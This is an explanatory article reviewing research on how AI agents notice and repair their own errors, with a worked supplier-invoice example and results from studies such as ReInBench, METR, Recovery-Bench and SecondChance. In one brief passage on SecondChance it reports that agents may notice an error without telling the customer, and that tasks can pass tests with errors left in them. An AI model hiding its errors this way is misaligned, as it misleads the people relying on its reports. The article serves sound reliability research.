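# How AI agents recover from errors on rare cases with little additional data

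## What counts as recovering from an error on a rare case?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, through software tools or on a computer screen, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write code, fill in web forms and process paperwork, and a single job can take hundreds of steps. Agents make mistakes during these jobs, and they eventually meet cases that their training hardly covered. One hope is that stronger models will repair more of these mistakes and need only a little extra data to get the unusual cases right. "Stronger" means more capable in general, and researchers vary strength by comparing models that differ in size, generation or benchmark score.

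An agent works in a loop. The model receives the goal and an observation (a web page, a file, an error message), may write out some reasoning, and picks an action. The harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context, carries out the action and returns a new observation. The step-by-step record of all this is the trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, a study of agents' errors on computer and web tasks, write the trace after step $t$ as

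$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

where $o$ stands for observations, $r$ for reasoning and $a$ for actions. The agent chooses its next action from the goal and this whole history. A mistake at step 3 is therefore still part of the input at step 30, unless the harness has trimmed it away, and so is any evidence that could expose it.

Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier invoices. For each document, it reads the total, records the amount in the ledger and queues a payment. One document in 1,000 is a credit note, which has a negative total because it reduces what the company owes, for example after a return of goods. The agent mistakes a −€480 credit note for an ordinary invoice, drops the minus sign and records a debt of €480, so the ledger now overstates what the company owes by €960.

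That wrong entry is an error, but it has not caused a failure so far. Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from the service the user required. If the agent compares the ledger with the supplier's statement before it queues the payment, sees the mismatch and reverses the entry, the run contains an error but no failure. The agent could also reverse the entry and still fail by later filing the whole batch under the wrong month.

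An agent self-recovers when it resolves an error in later steps without outside help. Duan and colleagues define the criterion for each error as an observable state showing that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. They date the self-recovery to the earliest step that meets this criterion, whether or not the agent finishes the task. The agent may restore an earlier state and continue from it (rollback) or take some other valid route. Failed repair attempts count as part of the same error, but a mistake that returns after a verified repair counts as a new one.

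In one trace from Duan and colleagues, an agent searching for a flight clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and types "SEA" there at the next step. It recognises the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search. Recognition and recovery are separate events here, but an agent can also recover without visibly recognising its error. For example, it can switch back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then choose the right product without mentioning the loop. Of the 725 self-recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded, 172 had no identifiable moment of recognition.

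Some errors also have effects that a later correction can't undo. A developer can reset a test database, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a sent message can't be unsent. Similarly, if the €480 has already left the company's account, fixing the ledger does not bring it back.

### Three abilities in one claim

Suppose a vendor reports that its new model "recovers better on credit notes". This could refer to any of three different abilities. The first is repair within a run, where the agent books a credit note wrongly and corrects the entry before the run ends. The second is handling a case at first meeting, where the agent correctly books the first credit note it sees in this job, so there is no error to recover from. The third is learning from a few examples, where an accountant corrects the agent on two credit notes and it gets the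 next one right.

An agent can correct its errors without learning from them. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while the agent works, and each new run normally starts with a fresh context. So an agent could make the same mistake on every credit note for a year, correct it every time, and have a perfect repair rate without having learned anything. For the lesson to carry over to later runs, the harness has to store a note or a developer has to train the model further.

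A model that makes fewer errors at first can have a lower repair rate, because the errors it still makes may be harder to fix. Suppose a weaker model gets 10 of 100 unusual documents wrong, then repairs the 6 easy ones. A stronger model gets those 6 right from the start, gets only the 4 hard ones wrong, and repairs 1. The stronger model's repair rate is 25%, compared with 60% for the weaker one, but it leaves 3 documents wrong instead of 4. Repair rates are hard to compare unless the models had similar errors to repair.

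### Why rare cases leave little to learn from

A rare case, or edge case, is a situation so uncommon that the training or operating data hold few examples of it or none. At one credit note per 1,000 documents, a company that has processed 10,000 documents has about 10 examples. A company with 3,000 documents expects three, but it has a real chance of having none at all:

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

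So a developer could test the agent on thousands of documents and still have a one-in-twenty chance of never seeing how it handles a credit note. Overall accuracy would not help much either, since an agent that gets every credit note wrong and everything else right still scores 99.9%.

The developer needs some of the few available examples to make a fix and others to check it. If 5 of the 10 credit notes are used to teach the agent, 5 remain for the test. Even if the agent gets all 5 right, that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

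Any one kind of rare case matters little to most companies, but rare cases matter a good deal together. If there are 50 kinds, each appearing once in 1,000 documents and never two in the same document, then 5% of documents are unusual in some way, and a batch of 100 contains at least one such document more than 99% of the time. No company is likely to have many examples of all 50 kinds.

Rarity also depends on whose data one counts. Credit notes are rare in this company's inbox, but accounting textbooks explain them at length, and a language model's training data probably covers them many times. A discount code that one supplier invented last month is rare everywhere. An agent might handle the credit note by using what the model learned in training, which it cannot do for the discount code.

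### What repair is worth over a long task

Let an agent make an error at a share $q$ of its steps and repair a share $s$ of those errors. If errors are independent of one another and every unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of completing $N$ steps successfully is

$$\bigl(1 - q(1-s)\bigr)^N$$

With an error rate of 2% and a task of 100 steps, this gives:

| Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Task length at which success is 50% |
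|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 13.3% | 34 steps |
| 55% | 0.9% | 40.5% | 77 steps |
| 90% | 0.2% | 81.9% | 346 steps |

Repairing 90% of errors does as much good as making a tenth as many. The gains also grow towards the top: five more points of repair add about 4 points of success to an agent that repairs 55% of its errors, and about 9 points to one that repairs 90%. (The middle row is no fantasy: Duan and colleagues measured 54.8% on computer-use tasks.)

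Both assumptions are false to some degree. Errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on long reasoning, reports state-tracking errors at 3.1% of steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% of steps that follow an error. This may be partly due to self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones, and partly due to hard stretches of a task that produce several errors in a row. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, so an agent without any repair would do better than 13%, but the runs that do go wrong are harder to repair.

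About a fifth of the runs in which Duan and colleagues saw no error repaired still completed the task, so treating every unrepaired error as fatal is too harsh. Repair also adds steps, and each one can introduce another error. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

Wang and colleagues' own model drops the assumption that an error either disappears at once or kills the task. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$ or fails for good with probability $b$. An error can therefore sit in the ledger for a while before it does damage, and the agent has to repair it before the run fails. Wang and colleagues set $q$ at 3% and $b$ at 5%, which are illustrative values, not measurements. After 100 steps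 about 10% of runs survive if the agent never repairs anything, and about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repair at each contaminated step. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. The chance that a contaminated run is repaired before it fails is $r/(r+b)$, or 83%, and $(1 - 0.03 \times 0.17)^{100}$ is about 0.6.

An agent's success rates on short and long tasks give only indirect evidence of how well it recovers from errors. The research organisation METR published such rates in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where a task's length is the time a human needs to complete it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the rates fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the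 whole task. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after new analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the hazard, the chance of failing next given success so far, falls as a task proceeds. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves pooled across tasks cannot show whether this is true. If some tasks are easy and others hard, and each has its own constant hazard, the longer tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy ones, so the pooled curve bends as though the hazard were falling within each task. Ord had raised the same concern in a footnote in 2025. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, but when Zhao used them to reanalyze METR's data, the results were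 mixed and depended on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. Finding out whether agents recover therefore requires examining the traces.

### What counts as additional data

Additional data means whatever someone supplies after the main training to fix a case. For the credit note, the simplest form is a sentence in the prompt saying that a negative total marks a credit note, which should be booked as a reduction. The developer could also paste in a few old credit notes with their correct entries, correct the agent during a run, or supply a demonstration, which is the full trace of someone doing the job properly. All of these can work through in-context learning, in which the model adapts to material in its context without any change to its weights. The fix then lasts only as long as the harness keeps supplying that material.

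Fine-tuning trains the model further on such examples so that its weights encode the lesson. In reinforcement learning, the model instead practises the task and receives rewards based on its attempts, for example on whether the ledger agrees with the supplier's statement.

These forms of data are counted in different units. If a developer has 10 credit notes and lets the model attempt each one 1,000 times, the model has learned from 10 scarce documents and 10,000 practice attempts. A claim that an agent needed "little data" should include both numbers and the amount of human labour, because one carefully written correction can cost more than a hundred automatically scored attempts.

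A model can improve after a few examples without learning anything new. It may already have had the information it needed about credit notes but not used it until an example prompted it to. This is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching. Transfer is when training on one task improves performance on another, such as when training on tax forms helps with credit notes.

*The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) describes sample efficiency as how much data one needs to see in a domain to operate "fluently and competently" there. This can mean either total sample efficiency, which is how much data a system needs to reach a level of skill from scratch, or marginal sample efficiency, which is how much more data an already trained system needs to learn one more thing.

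GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, needed far more text in total than a person does. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), roughly a thousand times what a person gets through by reading ten hours a week for twenty years. Yet once trained, GPT-3 could pick up many new text tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt. Most of the data had gone into building a system that could learn another task from little more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay, argues more generally that fast learning depends largely on what the learner brings to the task. How trained models compare with people in the additional data they need for a new task remains in dispute.

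The developer with 10 credit notes is asking about marginal efficiency, which will differ from case to case even for a single model. The model may need only one example to handle credit notes, because it has probably read about them, but it may need many more to learn the supplier's private discount code.

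## Do stronger models recover from their own mistakes more often?

On computer tasks, newer models have repaired a larger share of their errors than older ones. The most direct evidence comes from ReInBench, the dataset used in the study by Duan and colleagues. Its 1,259 traces contain 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The two models made different errors, so it is hard to say how much of this gap reflects better repair.

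### Repair rates in ReInBench

Duan and colleagues took existing agent traces from two collections. The desktop traces cover 358 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which agents operate browsers, documents and spreadsheets through the graphical interface. These agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The web traces cover 273 tasks from another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and all come from one agent that used GPT-5.

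Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently marked the errors and recoveries in each trace. Three researchers then checked every label. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole trace together and relabelled it. They could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, so they may have accepted some wrong labels.

The table gives each model's results. Errors per run are the error totals in ReInBench divided by the number of runs, and "shared tasks" are the desktop tasks on which all three models made errors.

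| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Repaired on shared tasks | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 43.8% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 64.4% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 52.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | – | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 20 points whether one counts all desktop tasks or only the shared ones, so easier tasks do not explain the lead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also left a third as many unrepaired errors per run, but better repair was the smaller part of that improvement. It made 1.9 times fewer errors, and the share it left unrepaired was 1.6 times smaller.

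Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors, so it left slightly fewer unrepaired per run. Choosing between them by repair rate alone would favor Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it left more errors unrepaired.

Across the three models, the agents repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. This doesn't establish that web errors are harder to repair, because GPT-5 produced all of the web traces and none of the desktop ones, and it worked in a different harness. The web traces also lack screenshots, so the annotators relied on text feedback and data about page elements and may have missed some repairs.

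The models also differed in which tasks they could rescue. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks on which every model made errors and at least one model repaired all of its own. All three models did so on only 7.8% of those tasks, and exactly one did so on 52.9%. If repair were one skill that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more of, the tasks it rescued should include most of those the others rescued. But with about one run per model on each task, luck accounts for some of the differences.

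The newer models did not repair errors noticeably faster. On shared tasks, each of the three models took a median of two steps from the start of an error to its repair. The median was also two steps across all desktop repairs, and three across web repairs. Agents usually noticed an error within about one step, if they visibly noticed it at all. On desktop tasks, they then repaired 73.3% of the noticed errors within two more steps. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps on a desktop task and 48 on a web task. An error counts as unrepaired if the run ends before the agent fixes it, so an agent with a tighter step limit could look worse at repair.

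### Does repair go with finishing the task?

ReInBench has 727 traces with at least one error and a recorded task result. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 20.6% of those where they repaired none, and 18.0% of those where they repaired only some.

Partial repair does no better than no repair, but the partly repaired runs were probably on harder tasks. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, while a run with no repair may contain only one. Task difficulty could also explain some of the 60.0%, since an easy task makes both repair and completion more likely.

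Coding agents show a similar pattern with much higher repair rates. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs of eight models on 99 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest errors, 2.09 per task, and repaired the largest share, 87.0%. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, made 2.97 per task and repaired 70.2%. Qwen 3 Coder is a partial exception because it made the most errors, 3.04 per task, but repaired 83.5% of them.

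Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates passed runs from failed ones. Agents repaired 95.0% of errors in passed runs and 73.5% in failed runs, while the number of errors per task differed less (2.09 against 2.71). The gap in repair rates is partly built into the comparison, because a run can hardly pass if the agent leaves a serious error in place.

The labels also call for some caution, because a language model assigned them and they are somewhat inconsistent. It labeled 42.0% of Nemotron's errors "fatal" and 70.2% as recovered, so at least 12% have both labels. Snorkel AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that developers should train models to recover.

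Neither dataset sorts errors by how rare the case was. Snorkel AI comes closest, noting that some tasks caused errors for every model that tried them. One such task, which involved exploiting a flaw in how a program manages its memory, produced 217 errors. Snorkel AI's suggested reasons include unfamiliar tools and set-ups that differ from the training data, but it did not test them. The gap between older and newer models therefore applies to errors in general, and it may be larger or smaller on rare cases.

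### After one repair, is the next one easier?

An agent that has repaired an error still has the repair in its context and could reuse it. To see whether this happens, Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error 76.0% of the time when it was of the same type as the first, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of the time when it was of a different type.

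When agents repaired a later error, they were also more likely to do so in no more steps than the earlier repair if both errors were of the same type (79.4%, compared with 52.5% for errors of different types). Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents benefit from their earlier experience, at least within one type of error.

But suppose that agents learn nothing from a repair and that errors come in only two types, easy ones that they repair 90% of the time and hard ones that they repair 20% of the time. Half of all first errors are of each type. Once an agent has repaired its first error, that error was probably an easy one:

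$$P(\text{easy} \mid \text{repaired}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

A later error of the same type is then probably easy too, and the agent repairs it 77% of the time (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2), compared with 33% for a later error of the other type, which is probably hard. So a difference in difficulty can produce a larger gap than the one in ReInBench without any learning.

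Errors in ReInBench seem to differ in difficulty from the start. Duan and colleagues trained ReCoF to predict, from the goal and up to five recent steps, whether an agent would repair an error that had just occurred. It caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that went unrepaired, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. If repair is this predictable when an error occurs, errors of an easy type should be easy the second time too.

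The pairing gives extra weight to runs with many errors. An agent that makes and repairs the same mistake five times in a row contributes ten pairs. In each pair, the agent repeated a kind of mistake it had already fixed, so whatever it had learned did not prevent the repeat. A better test would plant the same error in two sets of runs and let the agent repair a similar error beforehand in only one set.

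### How failures changed between GPT-4 and o1

METR made an early comparison of older and newer models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its researchers read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
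| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop in repeated actions is unlikely to be due to chance, and METR counted the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons for progress on long tasks. But while o1 had largely stopped repeating failed actions, it gave up too early twice as often as GPT-4. Repeating a failed action and giving up are both failures to get past an obstacle, and together they account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32.

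The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes every error that a model corrected in a run that succeeded. METR also notes that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. GPT-4 might have failed in other ways too if it had faced the same obstacles.

Since then, agents have become able to finish much longer tasks. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

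On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, based on reporting by The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

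Progress has been weaker on work that needs judgement. The update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that imply much shorter horizons. At 80% reliability, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

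Even if the horizons are right, they don't measure how much agents have improved at repair. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that recovering from errors during a run lengthens an agent's horizon, but avoiding those errors lengthens it just as much. By the simple formula for long tasks, a rise from 110 minutes to 40 hours could come from making 22 times fewer errors or from raising the repair rate from 55% to 98%.

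### When the strongest model repairs the fewest errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found the opposite pattern on grade-school maths. Li had three models attempt 500 of the more complex word problems from GSM8K, a standard question set. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions, without saying they were wrong, and asked it to check every step and correct any errors.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Repaired on request | 95% interval | Repaired within three rounds |
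|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% | 6 (20.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% | 114 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% | 90 (60.8%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, a pattern Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. But after one attempt at repair, it had only 25 wrong answers left, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5 and 105 for Claude 3 Haiku.

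The one-attempt result is weak evidence for a paradox. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and it would have repaired about 8 at the 27.8% rate of the two less accurate models combined. If all three models had the same underlying repair rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

The result is harder to dismiss after three rounds of checking and solving again, when DeepSeek had repaired 20.0% of its errors and the others more than 60%. A model that makes careless mistakes often gets the answer right on another try. DeepSeek mostly kept failing on the same problems, so its remaining errors seem to have been harder to fix.

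Some of the recorded errors may not have been real errors. If 1% of the answer keys were wrong and every model solved those problems correctly, each model would have 5 correct answers marked as errors, which it could "repair" only by giving a wrong answer. Those 5 would be a sixth of DeepSeek's errors but only 3% of GPT-3.5's, so a few bad keys would make an accurate model look worse at repair than it is.

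Li's explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem or setting it up wrongly, while weaker models make more calculation slips, which are easy to fix on a second look. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

This difference alone could account for the gap in repair rates. If both models were equally good at repair, fixing 36% of calculation slips and 11% of deeper errors, GPT-3.5 would repair 26.5% of its errors and DeepSeek 16.5%, almost exactly what Li measured.

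Claude 3 Haiku does not fit this pattern. Only 37% of its errors were calculation slips, so at the same rates it should have repaired about 20%, but it repaired 29.1%, the most of the three models. Depth may matter, but the share of deep errors does not predict how much these three models repair.

The error types are also unreliable because each model labelled its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a question may not detect the misunderstanding. DeepSeek's percentages can't come from all 30 of its errors, since no whole number out of 30 gives the reported 44% for misread problems.

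The study found that models could repair errors without recognising them. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10.1% of its wrong solutions to be wrong but repaired 29.1%, presumably because it sometimes solved the problem afresh. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% and repaired 26.8%. But Li tested recognition only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

For the same reason, the repair rates leave out any correct answers that a model spoils when asked to check them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* recommends that tests of self-correction count these as well as the repaired errors. DeepSeek started with 470 correct answers, so spoiling just over 1% of them would cancel its 5 repairs. GPT-3.5 would have had to spoil more than 13% of its correct answers to cancel its repairs.

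Li's results may be weak evidence about current agents. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are several generations old, and all three models had to find their errors by rereading their own work, without outside feedback. An agent can also run its code, open the file it has just saved or read an error message. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists the failure of self-correction without such outside evidence among the field's most important negative findings.

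### Why the errors left over matter

The error depth hypothesis describes the same situation as the earlier example of 100 unusual documents, in which the stronger model had only the hard errors left to repair. If $w(d)$ is the share of a model's errors that have difficulty $d$, and $r(d)$ is the chance that it repairs an error of that difficulty, its overall repair rate is

$$R = \sum_d w(d)\, r(d)$$

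A stronger model can have a higher $r(d)$ at every difficulty and still have a lower $R$, because a larger share of its errors are hard. This selection problem affects any comparison based on the errors that models happen to make.

If the errors that stronger models still make are harder to repair, repair has improved more than the ReInBench results suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of its own, even though the easy errors should have disappeared first.

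However, errors that are hard to avoid aren't always hard to repair. A stronger agent might stop misreading its instructions but still sometimes click the wrong button. A misreading can ruin a whole run, whereas a wrong click often takes one step to undo. In that case, selection would raise the stronger model's repair rate. For example, both Claude models could be equally good at repair, fixing 90% of wrong clicks and 20% of misreadings. They would still have the measured rates of 45.6% and 65.9% if wrong clicks made up 37% of the older model's errors and 66% of the newer one's.

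Two models can make different errors even on the same task. On the same spreadsheet, one may misread the request while the other selects the wrong cell. To separate a model's skill at repair from the kinds of errors it makes, researchers have to give every model the same error.

### Giving every model the same error

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes a test in which stronger models take over after a weaker one fails. GPT-4o mini first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. Letta kept only the failed runs and started other models with the altered files, altered settings and record of commands from those runs.

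The five models that Letta tested succeeded on 11.2% of these tasks on average, compared with 26.3% in the ordinary Terminal-Bench setting. Part of this drop may be due to task difficulty, since tasks that GPT-4o mini failed are likely to be harder than average. Unless the 26.3% refers to the same tasks, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the mess.

The models also ranked differently in recovery than from a fresh start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a fresh start, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery, although it scored only 20.2% from a fresh start. *Recovery-Bench*, the workshop paper on the benchmark, reports the same improvement for GPT-5. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving problems in a clean environment.

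Models' ranking on recovery can be expected to differ somewhat from their ranking on ordinary tasks, because an agent that inherits a failed attempt must first find out what state the computer is in and decide which earlier steps to trust. Letta varied what the new agent received. Models did worse than in the ordinary setting when they inherited only the altered environment, worse again when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. The failed attempts described in the extra information seem to have misled them, much as in self-conditioning, even though that information should have helped them diagnose the problem. A model that is good at disregarding a bad history would therefore rank higher on recovery without being better at the tasks themselves.

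But "separate ability" is a strong conclusion to draw from five models. Letta gives no margins of error, and a few tasks could change the order when scores are this low. The conclusion also depends on how strength is measured. GPT-5 was the newest of the five, and its 20.2% from a fresh start is surprisingly poor. If that score reflects a bad fit between GPT-5 and Letta's harness, the recovery ranking may match the models' general capability better than the fresh-start ranking does.

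Later results on the benchmark are lower still. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol, from 12 of these failed states. Each model made eight attempts at retrying the task, eight at verifying the result and eight at handing over to a replacement agent. The researchers used one attempt per option to choose the best option, then tested that choice on fresh attempts. Luna succeeded 1.4% of the time, Terra 4.5% and Sol 8.3%.

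These scores mix repair with the ability to follow the test's protocol, so they don't show that newer models have got worse at recovery. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model broke the protocol's rules, and those attempts counted as failures without reaching the program that checks the task. The differences between the three models are also uncertain because the test had only 12 starting states.

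Xu and colleagues also found that a common way of judging such tests can mislead. Researchers often repeat a test to see whether the same recovery option comes out best each time. Luna's results agreed 85.4% of the time, but only because every option had failed in both repeats and so tied for first. Rankings alone can't distinguish two options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time from two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time.

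*ContinuityBench*, a later framework, provides a fairer baseline than Letta's. It first runs each task without interruption, then runs it again, interrupts it, and has an agent resume with no history, a summary, or a summary plus the full record. This isolates the effect of picking up a half-finished task, although the task need not contain an error.

Another approach is to let the agent do its own work and break something along the way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran each task twice under the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. They then counted recovery only where the normal run had succeeded:

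$$\text{recovery rate} = P(\text{success with fault} \mid \text{success without fault})$$

This prevents a model from looking bad at repair merely because the task was beyond it. The main fault was a lost confirmation. With the invoice agent, the bank would make the payment, but the confirmation would never arrive. If the agent tries again, it pays the supplier twice.

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials without the fault. With the fault, they succeeded in 46.7% of the trials they had passed without it. On the ten tasks that allowed a comparison, the larger model recovered 44.5% of the time and the smaller one 54.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 27 points in the smaller model's favour to 8 points in the larger one's, so it's unclear which model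 recovers more often.

The models also had little influence over the outcome. In the simplest set-up, the harness re-sent a failed request up to three times, which duplicated the action in every trial on five of the tasks. On a wire transfer task, recovery rose from 65% to 100% once each request carried a key that let the server recognise repeats. A more capable model could make a difference only if it were free to check the account before trying again.

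Stronger models' advantage grew when tools failed in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026). Agents had to complete set tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while Gupta made some of their tools return errors. Improved written advice on recovery helped GPT-4o mini, but it could do little for Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, or for Claude, because they already completed every case where recovery was possible.

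These tasks were simple in that the prompt supplied the text the agents had to enter, so they only had to carry out the steps. A planted tool fault is also easier to notice than many of an agent's own mistakes, because the tool reports that something went wrong. An agent that has misread a credit note gets no such message, and the same misunderstanding may lead it to approve the result when it checks.

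## Why do some errors go unrepaired?

An agent can leave an error unrepaired because it gets no sign of the error, misreads the sign, has no way to fix the error, or has already done something it can't undo. In the invoice example, the ledger software accepts the wrong entry without warning. The supplier's statement later shows a mismatch of €960, but the agent may attribute it to a late payment. If the agent does trace the mismatch to the lost minus sign, it may lack permission to change the entry, and the €480 may already have left the company's account.

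### Does it help to tell the agent about the error?

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that ten open models had made in customer-service, tool-use and personal-app tasks. They froze each task just after the error and had 12 models continue from there with different amounts of help. The help made hardly any difference for most models.

| Help given | Errors corrected, all 12 models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol |
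|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 21% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2.3% | 21% |
| Location of the wrong action | 2.3% | 27% |
| Description of the error and a repair plan | 10.5% | 43% |

Many of these errors give the agent no sign that something went wrong. If an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reports success because it did what the agent asked. This may be one reason why the models repaired far fewer errors than the agents in ReInBench, where a wrong click often shows on the next screen. But the lack of a sign can't be the main obstacle for most models, or a notice would have helped them more.

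The repair plan helped much more, but it described both what the wrong action had changed and how to undo it. So the result doesn't show whether the models had failed to understand the fault or had understood it but didn't know how to fix it.

Some of the errors could not be fixed. Before the test, Dokme and colleagues carried out a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that another 15 were impossible to fix. They could do neither for the other 57, and the models corrected only four of those. The low rates are therefore partly due to the choice of errors. For example, given the location of each error, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 14 of the 38 customer-service errors, but only 18 of the 38 had a known fix. Even so, 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix were not corrected by any model, with or without the plan.

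Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error to the simulated customer in 74% of its customer-service runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. The other models may have missed the error, or noticed it and didn't mention it. A model can also mention an error without repairing it. With a plan, a small model called gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but corrected it in none of them.

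An agent can also finish the task without repairing the original error. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test still contained that error, in some cases a duplicate payment, so a developer could not have found these errors from the test result alone.

Some corrections also don't last. On the tool-use tasks, the agent corrected the error at some point in 84 runs with a repair plan, then undid the correction in 13 of them. In a separate check, the harness itself made the correction, and agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

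### How an agent's own record misleads it

An agent's earlier errors usually stay in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how such errors affect a model's later steps. Each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

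The task requires no planning, and the dictionary stays in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall anything from training. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But the best model tested, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

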